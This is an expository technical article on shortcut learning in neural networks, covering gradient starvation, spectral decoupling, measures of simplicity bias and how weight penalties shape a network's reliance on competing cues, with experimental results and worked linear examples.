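- batch normalization, which rescales the activations of each unit across a group of examples
- Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

The boundary stayed almost straight in every case. Pezeshki and colleagues averaged the boundaries over ten runs, so the result is fairly convincing for this dataset. But the task is very small, and horizontal position is unusually well suited to a network that starts with simple boundaries.

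### Penalizing the logits

Their remedy is called *spectral decoupling*. It replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the network's output scores:

loss = ln(1 + e^−*m*) + (λ/2)·*m*²

for each example, where λ sets the size of the penalty. (The squared score equals the squared margin, because the label is +1 or −1.) Pezeshki and colleagues explain the intuition by considering an example halfway through training. The network can reduce its loss by becoming more confident in a cue it already uses, or by learning a new one. Greater confidence in the old cue also raises the margins of all the other examples that contain it, and the penalty makes this costly.

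In the linearized network, the new penalty removes the terms that link the examples to one another. Each example's margin *m* then moves towards the value at which σ(−*m*) = λ*m*, regardless of the other examples' margins.

But the penalty doesn't change the balance between two cues that coincide in every example, at least in the linear network. It changes the gradient of both weights by the same factor, so *w1* is still three times *w2*. With λ = 0.1, training stops at a margin of about 1.6, of which colour supplies 1.47 and shape 0.16, still a 9 to 1 split.

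This changes when the cues conflict on some examples. If the target contributes *t* to the margin and the proxy contributes *p*, the margin is *t* + *p* where the cues agree and *t* − *p* where they conflict, and these are equal only if *p* = 0. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a more general version in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, for data that also contain random noise. If there are more examples than input dimensions and the proxy is sometimes wrong, a linear classifier with the same margin on every example must rely on the target alone.

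The proof needs a proxy that is sometimes wrong, but in the two-moon experiment spectral decoupling produced a curved boundary that used both positions, even though horizontal position separates the classes perfectly. This is probably because horizontal position alone gives points near the gap small margins and points far from it large ones, so the network can even out its margins by also using vertical position. Spectral decoupling may therefore help even when a proxy makes no mistakes, if the proxy's strength varies between examples. The colour cue in the linear model has the same strength in every example, so it must sometimes be wrong for spectral decoupling to help.

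Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate their aim with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on it could learn chess or just follow the arrows. They argue that the problem is that training no longer pushes the network to learn chess once it has learned the arrows, not that it learns the arrows at all. If the arrows are always right and equally clear, this is close to the case where, according to the linear analysis, the remedy doesn't change the split.

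### Results on digits and faces

Pezeshki and colleagues ran two image tests with a known proxy, and in both the proxy was sometimes wrong. In the first, the network had to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. They coloured the digits so that colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the group, but in only 10% of the test images. They also flipped a quarter of the labels, so a network that used only shape could reach at most 75% accuracy.

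| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary, on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimization looks for cues whose relation to the label is stable across separate groups of training data, so it needs a record of which group each image came from. Spectral decoupling did about as well without that information.

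The network trained with spectral decoupling still used colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the colour, it and the ordinary network both scored 9.4%, so both were following the misleading colour. A network trained with invariant risk minimization scored 49.6%, close to guessing. The ordinary network's predictions from colour alone had very high confidence. Those of the network trained with spectral decoupling had much lower confidence, and digit shape usually outweighed colour in that network when both were present. Spectral decoupling therefore made the network rely on both cues instead of mainly on colour.

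Colour also predicted the training labels better than shape did in this experiment, at about 85% against 75%. Spectral decoupling could improve test accuracy only by lowering training accuracy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the case in which a network neglects an equally good cue.

The second test used about 162,000 photographs of celebrities, which a network had to classify as blond or dark-haired. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images, so gender was a useful proxy for hair color. An ordinary network was right on 94.6% of test images on average, but on only 40.4% of those in the group it classified least accurately. With spectral decoupling, these figures were 91.6% and 83.2%.

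Those gains depended on a lot of tuning. For the digits, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings using the test data and switched the penalty on only after 450 training steps. On the web page for *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki calls this "cheating" and treats the result as a probe of what the network relies on. For the faces, they penalized each score's distance from a chosen value instead of the score's size, and tuned four numbers to maximize accuracy on the worst-performing group.

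Others found a smaller benefit. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* retests spectral decoupling on the faces and two other datasets. One asks for the type of bird in a photograph, where the background is the proxy, and the other asks whether an online comment is toxic, where mentions of demographic groups are the proxy. Puli and colleagues tuned each method with and without validation data that labelled the groups, and report accuracy on the worst group:

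| Method and tuning | Faces | Birds | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling, with group labels | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary, without group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling, without group labels | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

Spectral decoupling helped every time, though each result is an average over only two seeds. On the face images, its advantage was about 9 points with group labels, compared with 43 in the original paper. Spectral decoupling scored similarly in both papers, so most of the difference comes from the ordinary network, which did far better after Puli and colleagues tuned its learning rate and weight decay.

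*Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) likewise reports that the simple penalty gave no improvement on images with an artificially dominant cue. The version with extra settings raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points over weight decay, after extensive tuning on the test set. The remedy can work, but it is unlikely to do so with default settings.

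### Is starvation the right explanation?

Puli and colleagues also argue that gradient starvation does not explain why networks prefer shortcuts in the long run. In their experiment, one input always equals the label. A second input is ten times as large but agrees with the label only 90% of the time, and 298 more inputs are random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 such examples and tested it on data where the large input disagreed with the label 90% of the time. The classifier fitted the training data perfectly but scored below 40% on the test data, even after 50,000 passes through the training set.

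The theorem in *Gradient Starvation* doesn't apply here because its assumption about mixing implies that any two examples are nearly perpendicular, while examples that share the large input overlap heavily. Even so, the classifier relied on the shortcut, and spectral decoupling fixed the problem.

Their alternative explanation is that gradient descent on separable data slowly approaches the *max-margin* solution, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 using the smallest possible weights. The large input needs only a small weight to have a big effect. Using it alone would misclassify 10% of the examples, but the classifier can memorise those from the noise. Under the conditions of their theorem, this combination requires smaller weights overall than relying mainly on the smaller, perfect input.

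This argument depends on noise. Without it, a linear max-margin classifier trained on data with conflict cases would drop the shortcut entirely, by the same arithmetic as above. If there are no conflict cases, the two explanations make the same prediction. The smallest weights that give a margin of 1 with strengths 3 and 1 are 0.3 and 0.1, so colour contributes 0.9 and shape 0.1. Gradient descent from zero keeps these proportions throughout training.

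There is also a problem with the idea of *strength*, which mixes predictivity with availability, the two properties that Hermann and colleagues separated. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) acknowledges this in a linear model with a perfect target of strength β_c and a proxy of strength β_s that is right with probability α. Its condition for the proxy to dominate is

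β_s·(2α − 1) > β_c.

With strengths 3 and 1, the proxy meets this condition if it is right more than two-thirds of the time. We therefore can't tell from a large measured strength alone whether adding more conflict cases or making the proxy less conspicuous would work better.

### Evidence from 2026

The theory of starvation no longer depends on linearized networks. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse an ordinary network with one hidden layer and train all its weights by gradient descent. The inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match, so neither entry alone predicts the label. The third entry is a proxy that agrees with the label in all but a fraction *r* of examples.

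Early in training, the weights for the proxy and the target both grow exponentially, but the proxy has a much larger head start. At this stage the target lags, but its growth is not yet suppressed. Once the proxy produces large margins on the examples it fits, the growth of the target's weights shrinks exponentially with those margins. This suppression comes from the factor σ(−*m*), here in a nonlinear network.

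LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the cues conflict in few enough training examples, the network ends up almost always right when they agree and almost always wrong when they conflict. This happens even when there is enough training data to learn the target if the proxy were absent. The theorem only covers training up to that point, so it doesn't show that the target would stay suppressed forever.

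If conflict cases make up a fixed share of the data, they eventually push back. Examples that fit the proxy strengthen it by an amount proportional to (1 − *r*)·σ(−*m*), while conflict cases weaken it by an amount proportional to *r*·σ(*m*). The two balance at a margin of ln((1 − *r*)/*r*), so the signal for the target stops shrinking. In a simplified version of the equations with a single hidden unit, the target then grows exponentially at the rate 2*r*(1 − *r*)·ln((1 − *r*)/*r*). Putting in the conflict rates used earlier gives:

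| Proxy is wrong on | Proxy's margin levels off at | Growth rate of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 |
| 0% | never | approaches 0 |

The time the target needs to overtake the proxy is roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate, so cutting conflict cases from 10% to 0.1% makes that time about 30 times longer. These rates come from idealized equations. In one of LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, with 100 inputs and 10% conflict cases, the target was still heavily suppressed when training ended. In runs with enough conflict cases, some units began to learn the target after about 500 steps while others kept the proxy, so the trained networks contained both cues in largely separate groups of units.

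*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measures the gradient directly in networks that classify linked items in a graph from their pictures and text. When the networks trained on one loss shared by both kinds of input, the gradient reaching the part that handles pictures rose briefly, then collapsed as the dominant input reduced the loss. Using a separate loss for each kind of input sustained this gradient. This is consistent with gradient starvation, though a separate loss for pictures would supply some gradient even without starvation.

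Other work uses "gradient starvation" for a different effect. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that transformers learn grammatical patterns before meaning because the loss curves more steeply in the directions that encode grammar. Near a minimum, the gradient in each direction is the curvature multiplied by the remaining error, so the network makes much slower progress in flatter directions. In this approximation, each direction improves at its own rate, so learning grammar doesn't slow the learning of meaning, and removing the grammatical cue wouldn't speed it up. The cue for meaning is therefore slow but not starved under the definition of Pezeshki and colleagues. An experiment can distinguish the two effects by training a second network without the faster cue, but not by only recording the order in which one network learns both cues.

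It is also unclear when suppression becomes complete exclusion. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits a test that Shah and colleagues devised in 2020. Each image joins a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck, so either half predicts the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues found that none of their networks used the photograph, despite changes in size and regularization. The 2026 study reports a way to find networks that do use it, by treating the top-ranked components of a spectral analysis as the most important features. Networks could therefore learn the photographs alongside the digits, but ordinary training had not led to networks that used them.

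In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) found neglected cues by training several networks at once and penalizing them when their outputs were sensitive to the input in similar ways, which pushed them to fit the same data differently. Teney and colleagues point out that choosing a solution that works on new kinds of data still requires information beyond the original examples, such as data from several environments.

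## Predicting which cue wins

Gradient starvation explains how learning one cue early can hinder a network from learning another, but not which cue the network learns first. Predicting that requires a measure of how easy each cue is to learn. Researchers have proposed several measures, which don't always rank cues the same way.

### Four measures of an easy cue

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a cue is by counting *linear pieces*, the fewest straight segments a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that cue alone. When the cue is a single number, each segment is a cut-off value. The boundary needs one cut-off if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, and four if the two classes lie in five alternating bands.

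In *What shapes feature representations*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) pass images through an untrained network with random weights and train a linear decoder to read each cue from the activations. They use the decoder's accuracy to measure how easy the cue is.

A third measure is *signal size*, the factor that multiplies a cue before it reaches the network. In the linear model of the yellow line, this was 3 for colour and 1 for shape.

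The fourth comes from the *neural tangent kernel*, a table showing, for every pair of examples, how far a small training step on one moves the network's output on the other. The eigenvectors of this table are patterns of outputs across the examples, each with an eigenvalue λ. In a very wide network trained with squared error, the error along a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλ*t*), where η is the step size and *t* the training time. By the time the network has removed 99% of its error along a pattern with eigenvalue 9, it has removed only 40% along one with eigenvalue 1.

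| Measure | Favoured cue | Prediction for the linear model of the yellow line |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | needs the fewest cut-offs | tie, one each |
| Decodability before training | easiest to read from the untrained network | tie, both perfectly readable |
| Signal size | enters with the largest values | colour, 3 to 1 |
| Kernel eigenvalue | matches the patterns with the largest eigenvalues | colour, 9 to 1 |

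The last row assumes inputs in which colour and shape vary independently. Counting pieces leaves out signal strength, while signal size does not account for how much computation a cue requires. Kernel eigenvalues reflect both, but in a network of ordinary width the kernel changes during training. The description length that Marty and colleagues estimate could also predict which cue wins, but measuring it requires training networks on each cue separately.

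### One simple cue among many complex ones

The strongest evidence that networks can use one cue exclusively comes from Shah and colleagues' *slab* datasets. In one, each input has 50 numbers. A single cut-off on the first number separates the classes. Each of the other 49 is a slab cue, on which the classes alternate across five bands. Any one of the 50 is enough to predict every label. Shah and colleagues also randomly rotated the data so that no cue matched a single input coordinate.

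They trained several kinds of network, then shuffled cues across the test examples. When they shuffled the simple cue, the networks ranked positive examples above negative ones no better than chance. When they shuffled all 49 slab cues, the ranking stayed perfect and the distribution of the networks' scores hardly changed. This is better evidence than unchanged predicted labels would be, because the (0.9, 0.1) network's labels would also stay the same.

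The networks could learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple cue, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy. But when a dataset had one simple cue and 249 slabs, even a network with 2,000 hidden units ignored the slabs. A nonlinear cue can also win if it is simpler than the others. In another dataset, one cue had five bands and the others had seven, and the networks relied only on the five-band cue.

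The joined images of digits and photographs, known as MNIST-CIFAR, gave the same result. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and shuffling the photographs had no effect on their predictions. Shah and colleagues also looked for one small change that would alter a network's predictions on many images, and 99.3% of the change they found fell on the digit. The photographs were a slightly weaker cue, though, as a network trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports networks that do use the photographs, so this outcome isn't inevitable.

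Networks can prefer a simple cue even when it is unreliable. Shah and colleagues placed 10% of the examples in a narrow zone where the simple cue doesn't help predict the label, which limits its accuracy to 95%. The other cues had seven bands and always predicted the label correctly. Six networks of different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and shuffling the simple cue reduced their accuracy to chance. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't change this.

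The same networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training data, more than the simple cue alone allows. They had presumably memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning a slab. This is hard to reconcile with how an ideal compressor would behave. A slab cue would save it 0.1 bits per label, so it should switch once the number of examples exceeds ten times the extra bits the slab rule needs. Those extra bits should be few, because a seven-band rule has only five more cut-offs than a linear one. Either the rule takes far more bits to encode in a network than in a program, or gradient descent doesn't find it while the simple cue is present.

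### Two theorems about exclusive use

Shah and colleagues proved a version of their result for networks with one hidden layer. Each input has a linear coordinate equal to the label *y*, a three-band coordinate, and *d* − 2 coordinates of random noise. The three-band coordinate is 0 when *y* = −1, and either +1 or −1 with equal probability when *y* = +1. After a few large gradient steps, the network classifies nearly all new examples correctly. By then, its weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √*d* times as large as those on the three-band coordinate, which have barely moved from their starting values.

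The banded coordinate averages zero for both labels, so raising its weight early in training helps about as many examples as it hurts. The proof also uses the hinge loss, which gives no learning signal once an example's margin reaches 1. The linear coordinate brings the margin close to 1 within those few steps, so little signal remains for the banded one. The theorem doesn't cover long training with cross-entropy, where the signal never quite reaches zero.

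In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain conditions, the final network's output depends on a single linear cue, however many other cues could also classify the data perfectly. Their theorem covers infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with cross-entropy from a scale of initial weights that lets the hidden units change substantially. It assumes that the cues are independent of one another once the label is known, and that exactly one cue, the linear one, can separate the classes with a single cut-off and a sufficiently wide gap. It also assumes that training converges and that some technical conditions hold.

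The two papers seem to disagree about margins because they use the word in different senses. Shah and colleagues argue that a network which ignores the slabs gives up a large margin, by which they mean the distance an input must move before its label changes. That distance is greater if the network uses many cues. Morwani and colleagues derive exclusive use from the fact that training maximises the margin, by which they mean the smallest score that the network gives the correct label, for a fixed overall size of weights. Getting a high score from a banded cue takes several hidden units that partly cancel one another, so it uses more weight.

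Both theorems depend on a linear cue competing with nonlinear ones. Neither applies to yellowness and line shape in the two-cue model, because each cue needs only one cut-off.

### Reading the winner from an untrained network

Hermann and Lampinen tested decodability on images of objects with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In two standard image networks with random weights, colour was the easiest cue to decode, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these cues always predicted the label. After training, colour was still easier to decode than shape, and shape was still easier than texture, so decodability before training had predicted the order. The weaker cue sometimes became harder to decode than it was before training, even though it predicted every label.

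These image experiments measured what the networks encoded, which may differ from what they relied on. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) examines networks in which each cue determines exactly one output, so all the cues have equivalent roles. The easier cues still dominated the networks' representations.

Hermann and Lampinen measured reliance directly in a second experiment with 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs carried an easy cue that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard cue that depends on whether two things differ and so needs a hidden layer. The hard cue was right 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy cue even when it was right only 80% of the time. Again, the networks preferred the cue that was easier to decode before training.

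The preference for the less accurate cue may partly reflect the small training set of 256 examples. A label takes about 0.72 bits to encode given the easy cue and 0.47 given the hard one, so using the hard cue shortens the encoding of the whole set by only 65 bits. An ideal compressor limited to one cue would therefore also use the easy one if the hard rule took more than 65 extra bits to describe. Shah and colleagues' noisy slab experiment is better evidence of a lasting preference, because its networks had enough data to learn the slabs.

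### Trading predictivity against availability

Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately. For each example, they chose a label *y* of +1 or −1 and then drew two numbers, *z_s* for the shortcut and *z_c* for the core cue, from bell curves centred on *y*·μ_*s* and *y*·μ_*c*. The sign of each number is that cue's guess at the label, so μ determines how often the guess is right. A μ of about 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9. They then combined the two numbers into one input:

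*x* = α_*s*·*z_s*·*w_s* + α_*c*·*z_c*·*w_c*

Here *w_s* and *w_c* are random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each α is a signal size. Other experiments made the core cue less available by *nesting* it, which means passing it through extra nonlinear layers before the network received it.

Because both cues are imperfect, the best possible classifier generally uses both. Some reliance on the shortcut is therefore justified, and Hermann and colleagues subtract it:

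shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

If *ŷ* is the network's decision (+1 or −1), the reliance score can be written as

reliance = |average of *ŷ*·sign(*z_s*)| − |average of *ŷ*·sign(*z_c*)|

where the averages run over the grid of test inputs. A network that uses only the shortcut scores 1, one that uses only the core cue scores −1, and one that weighs them equally scores 0. A linear network with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 scores about 0.89 on an evenly spaced square grid.

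When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the one with the larger signal. When the shortcut's signal was sufficiently larger than the core cue's, they relied more on the shortcut even if it was less predictive. In a test where the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core cue and had a predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. Networks with nonlinear hidden units were also more biased toward it than linear ones.

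Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each object carried one of the cues. They made the circle up to five times as large as the square and trained an image network from scratch. The larger the circle, the more the network relied on its colour. When the circle was four times as large, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even if it was the less predictive cue. This may help explain why networks often use the background of a photograph, which usually covers more of the image than the object does.

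### Do linear networks lack the bias?

Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks were relatively unbiased, but in the linear model of the yellow line, colour contributed nine times as much to the margin as shape. The results differ because linear networks avoid the bias only when the training data separate the cues. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the two cues often disagree, so there is a single best linear rule. If one cue is enlarged, the network learns a smaller weight for it and makes the same decisions. When two cues always coincide, every split between them fits the data equally well, so the signal sizes can determine the split.

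Hermann and colleagues also prove that a linear network has no bias towards the more available cue, but their measure of bias can't detect when a network weights one cue nine times as heavily as another. They use the kernel approximation for very wide networks and assume that examples vary little within each class. They measure how much the direction of the learned function changes when one cue is rescaled. The linear kernel in this approximation has only one pattern to learn, so rescaling a cue changes the function's size but not its direction. The function weights each cue by α²·μ, so equally predictive cues of sizes 3 and 1 again have weights in a 9-to-1 ratio.

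For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, the theory gives a usable rule. The function is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product α·μ. If the core cue has a predictivity of 0.9, the shortcut must be larger than it by the following factor to win:

| Predictivity of the shortcut | Signal size needed, relative to the core cue |
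|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.85 | 1.24 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 5.1 |

These thresholds are rough. The proof replaces the kernel with a quadratic approximation, and the difference between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The theorem predicts which cue is preferred, but not how strongly. The experiments support the general trade-off more strongly than the theorem supports any particular threshold.

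### Several perfect cues at once

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose*, tested up to four cues together, each of which predicted the training label perfectly. They named their setup WCST-ML, after a psychological test in which people work out the rule for sorting cards. In the training images of simple figures, the four cues were colour, scale, shape and orientation. The researchers then tested the networks on all combinations of the cues and scored the answers against each cue separately.

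Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network ten times each, from different random weights, and all three relied mostly on colour. For two of them, predictions matched the colour label on nearly 100% of the test images and the label for each other cue on about a third, as expected by chance with three labels. The third, a convolutional network called ResNet20, also used some scale, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. The study recorded only predicted labels, so other cues may have contributed slightly even when predictions matched colour almost perfectly.

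On photographs of faces, in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, no cue was that dominant. All three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But none of these cues fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on familiar combinations, so Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue.

They explain the preferences through the volume of *parameter space*, the set of all possible weight settings. If many more settings follow colour than follow orientation, training is more likely to arrive at one that follows colour. They draw on an earlier result about the probability *p* that randomly chosen weights produce a function *f*:

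*p*(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*a*·*K*(*f*) + *b*)

*K*(*f*) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants that don't depend on *f*. The formula's upper limit falls exponentially as the function becomes more complex, so complex functions must be rare, though some simple functions may be rare too. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises separate work that also found a bias towards simple functions in networks with random weights and attributed it to activation functions such as ReLU.

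To estimate the complexity of each cue, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest ResNet20 that could memorise its labels. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 parameters could not memorise the orientation labels. ResNet20 preferred the cues in the same order.

They also started from networks that already followed one cue, moved the weights by random amounts, and retrained on the images where all the cues agree. Networks that followed colour returned to it even after large moves, while those that followed another cue switched to colour more often as the moves got larger. This supports the idea that colour occupies a larger region of parameter space. However, the region for shape was larger than the region for scale in this test, even though ResNet20 prefers scale to shape.

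The volume argument compares networks that rely only on colour with networks that rely only on some other cue. Many weight settings that mix the cues also fit the training data, and Scimeca and colleagues don't estimate how much of parameter space they occupy. The argument can therefore explain why colour beats orientation, but not why a network would use colour alone.

### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

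*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to explain preferences that come from unbalanced data. It analyses linear networks on clustered data, where most examples are in clusters that fit the shortcut. An eigenfunction extends one of the kernel's patterns to all possible inputs. Eigenfunctions that point towards large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

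The shortcut can also keep its advantage after training. Suppose the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, each at distance *m* from zero. If a cluster contains a share π of the examples and the average variance within clusters is *v*, the network's final weight for that cluster's direction has size

π·*m* / (*v* + π·*m*²).

With *m* = 1, a cluster that fits the shortcut might hold 47.5% of the examples and a cluster of conflict cases 2.5%. The weights are then about 0.49 and 0.05 if *v* is 0.5, a ratio of ten to one, but about 1.00 and 0.96 if *v* is 0.001. An imbalance in the data therefore produces a lasting preference only if the examples within each cluster vary enough. Lim and colleagues also show that a very strong spectral decoupling penalty gives the same decision boundary as squared error, which still favours the shortcut in this setting.

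A larger *m* raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight, so the cue a network learns fastest won't always have the largest weight. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the kernel's use in predicting what a trained network relies on.

They also define availability for real datasets, as the alignment between the kernel and the labels that a cue would assign:

availability = *g*ᵀ*K**g* / (‖*g*‖²·‖*K*‖)

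*K* is now the kernel, *g* is the list of labels the cue assigns to the examples, and the bars denote overall size. In images with a marked corner, enlarging the mark from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels raised its availability. Lim and colleagues also took a pretrained image network and trained it further on photographs of birds and celebrities. There, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true ones. This second result is weaker evidence that availability predicts reliance, because they chose the shortcut labels by looking at the trained network's mistakes.

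When two cues always agree, they assign the same label to every training example, so *g* and availability are identical for both. A decoder trained on those examples would also be the same for both. Either measure can separate the cues only on inputs where they vary independently.

### Natural data and pretrained networks

Most of these results come from datasets that researchers built so that one cue was much easier than the others. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that earlier measures of simplicity bias had mainly covered simple models and low-dimensional inputs. It examines CLIP, a family of large image models, by measuring how sensitive their outputs are to coarse and fine detail. After further training, models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on images from new distributions, while more complex ones resisted adversarial attacks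 better. So on natural images the simpler cue is sometimes the one that generalises, and you can't identify the proxy by simplicity alone.

The trade-off between predictivity and availability appears in natural images. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on photographs that combine land birds or water birds with land or water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, the networks' accuracy on mismatched images fell much further than a statistically optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird or removing parts of the background made the networks rely more on the bird. The researchers saw similar effects when they trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, though pretraining seemed to help.

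Evidence for completely exclusive use in pretrained networks is weaker. Morwani and colleagues took 2,048 features from a pretrained image network and trained a small network with one hidden layer on them. They then looked for a few directions in the feature space that determined its decisions. To test these, they combined the chosen directions from one image with everything else from another:

| Task | Directions kept | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with everything else replaced | Change in scores |
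|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of ImageNet classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 29% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 34% |
| Birds on backgrounds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 25% |
| Digits joined to photographs | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 39% |

A few directions determine most of the decisions, but replacing the rest changes the scores by a quarter or more. This is closer to an unequal mixture than to exclusive use of those few. A direction in a pretrained network may also combine cues that a person would consider separate, such as the bird and the water, so a network that depends on one direction may still depend on both cues.

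*Belief-Sim* (2026) reports low reliance on shortcuts in language models trained to simulate how susceptible different demographic groups are to misinformation. When only the final part of a model had been trained, removing or altering a shortcut almost never changed its answer. Training all the weights led to more changes, up to 11% of answers for one model on one test set. The low rate is encouraging, but a model that uses several cues redundantly would also rarely change its answer when one of them is removed or altered.

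The order in which networks prefer cues therefore carries over to natural data better than the claim that they ignore the losing cue. Pretraining can also change that order, since a cue that once needed several layers of computation may become one that a linear layer can extract. Measurements on a network with random weights are therefore weak evidence about a pretrained one.

### A short procedure

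These results suggest a way to predict which of two cues a network will rely on more:

1. Measure how often each cue predicts the training label. If one cue is both more predictive and easier, expect it to win.
2. Collect or build a set of inputs in which the cues vary independently. It doesn't have to be part of the training data.
3. Take the network exactly as it will be when training starts, with its random or pretrained weights. Measure how well a linear decoder reads each cue from it and, if practical, each cue's kernel availability.
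4. Using the intended recipe, train small trial networks on each cue alone and compare how many examples they need.
5. If these measures agree, predict that the network will weigh the easier cue more heavily. If the harder cue is more predictive, treat the α·μ rule and the crossover formula as rough guides to whether it can catch up.

Predicting that a network will use only one cue is a stronger prediction. It is reasonable when the network is trained from scratch with a recipe like those in the slab experiments, and one cue requires a much simpler boundary than the others. If two cues are similarly complex and differ only in signal size, the network is more likely to use both, but unequally.

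The procedure gives no prediction when the measures disagree or the cues come out nearly equal. Small details of the recipe can then decide the outcome, as the background textures did for the yellow-line agents. The procedure also fails if the network uses a cue that nobody listed, as the face experiments suggest can happen.

The winning cue may also vary from one input to another within the same model. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training* (2026) describes models trained to solve arithmetic problems by writing out intermediate steps. When a problem contained one of a few values, a shortcut let the models skip a step. Throughout training, the models skipped steps more often on these problems. A prediction for such a model has to specify the kind of problem as well as the cue.

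## How weight penalties, initial scale and dropout concentrate or spread reliance

The procedure above assumes a fixed training recipe, but the recipe also affects how much a network relies on each cue. In the linear model of the yellow line, colour enters at strength 3 and shape at strength 1. With the same cues and data, changing the weight penalty, the initial weights or the use of dropout can move colour's share of the margin anywhere from a half to nearly all.

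### Penalties on the weights

Suppose training must give every example a margin of 1, so 3·*w1* + *w2* = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, and a weight penalty selects one.

Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest for the pair 0.3 and 0.1, giving the familiar 9-to-1 split. If the penalty is instead the sum of the absolute weights, the pair with the smallest penalty is 1/3 and 0, and colour contributes everything. The penalty for that pair is 0.33, compared with 0.40 for 0.3 and 0.1.

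Squaring a small number makes it much smaller, so under the squared penalty the first bit of weight on shape adds almost nothing, and the solution with the lowest penalty always includes some. The absolute penalty rises by the same amount for every unit of weight, and a unit on colour adds three times as much margin as a unit on shape.

More generally, with the penalty |*w1*|^*q* + |*w2*|^*q*, where *q* is above 1, the weights with the smallest penalty give contributions in the ratio 3^(*q*/(*q* − 1)) to 1.

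| Power *q* | Colour's contribution relative to shape's |
|---|---|
| Very large (only the largest weight counts) | 3 to 1 |
| 2 (squared weights) | 9 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 27 to 1 |
| 1.1 | about 177,000 to 1 |
| 1 (absolute weights) | colour only |

The ratio never falls below 3 to 1, so no penalty of this form makes the two cues count equally.

In a two-layer network, ordinary weight decay can behave like the absolute-value penalty. Suppose each cue passes through its own hidden unit, with weight *u* into the unit and *v* out of it, so that the cue's overall weight is *w* = *u*·*v*. For a given *w*, *u*² + *v*² is smallest when *u* and *v* are equal in size, and its value is then 2·|*w*|. Penalising the squares in both layers therefore amounts to penalising |*w*|, which puts all the weight on colour. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*,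 note that with *D* such layers the penalty depends on |*w*| raised to the power 2/*D*, which is below 1 when there are more than two layers.

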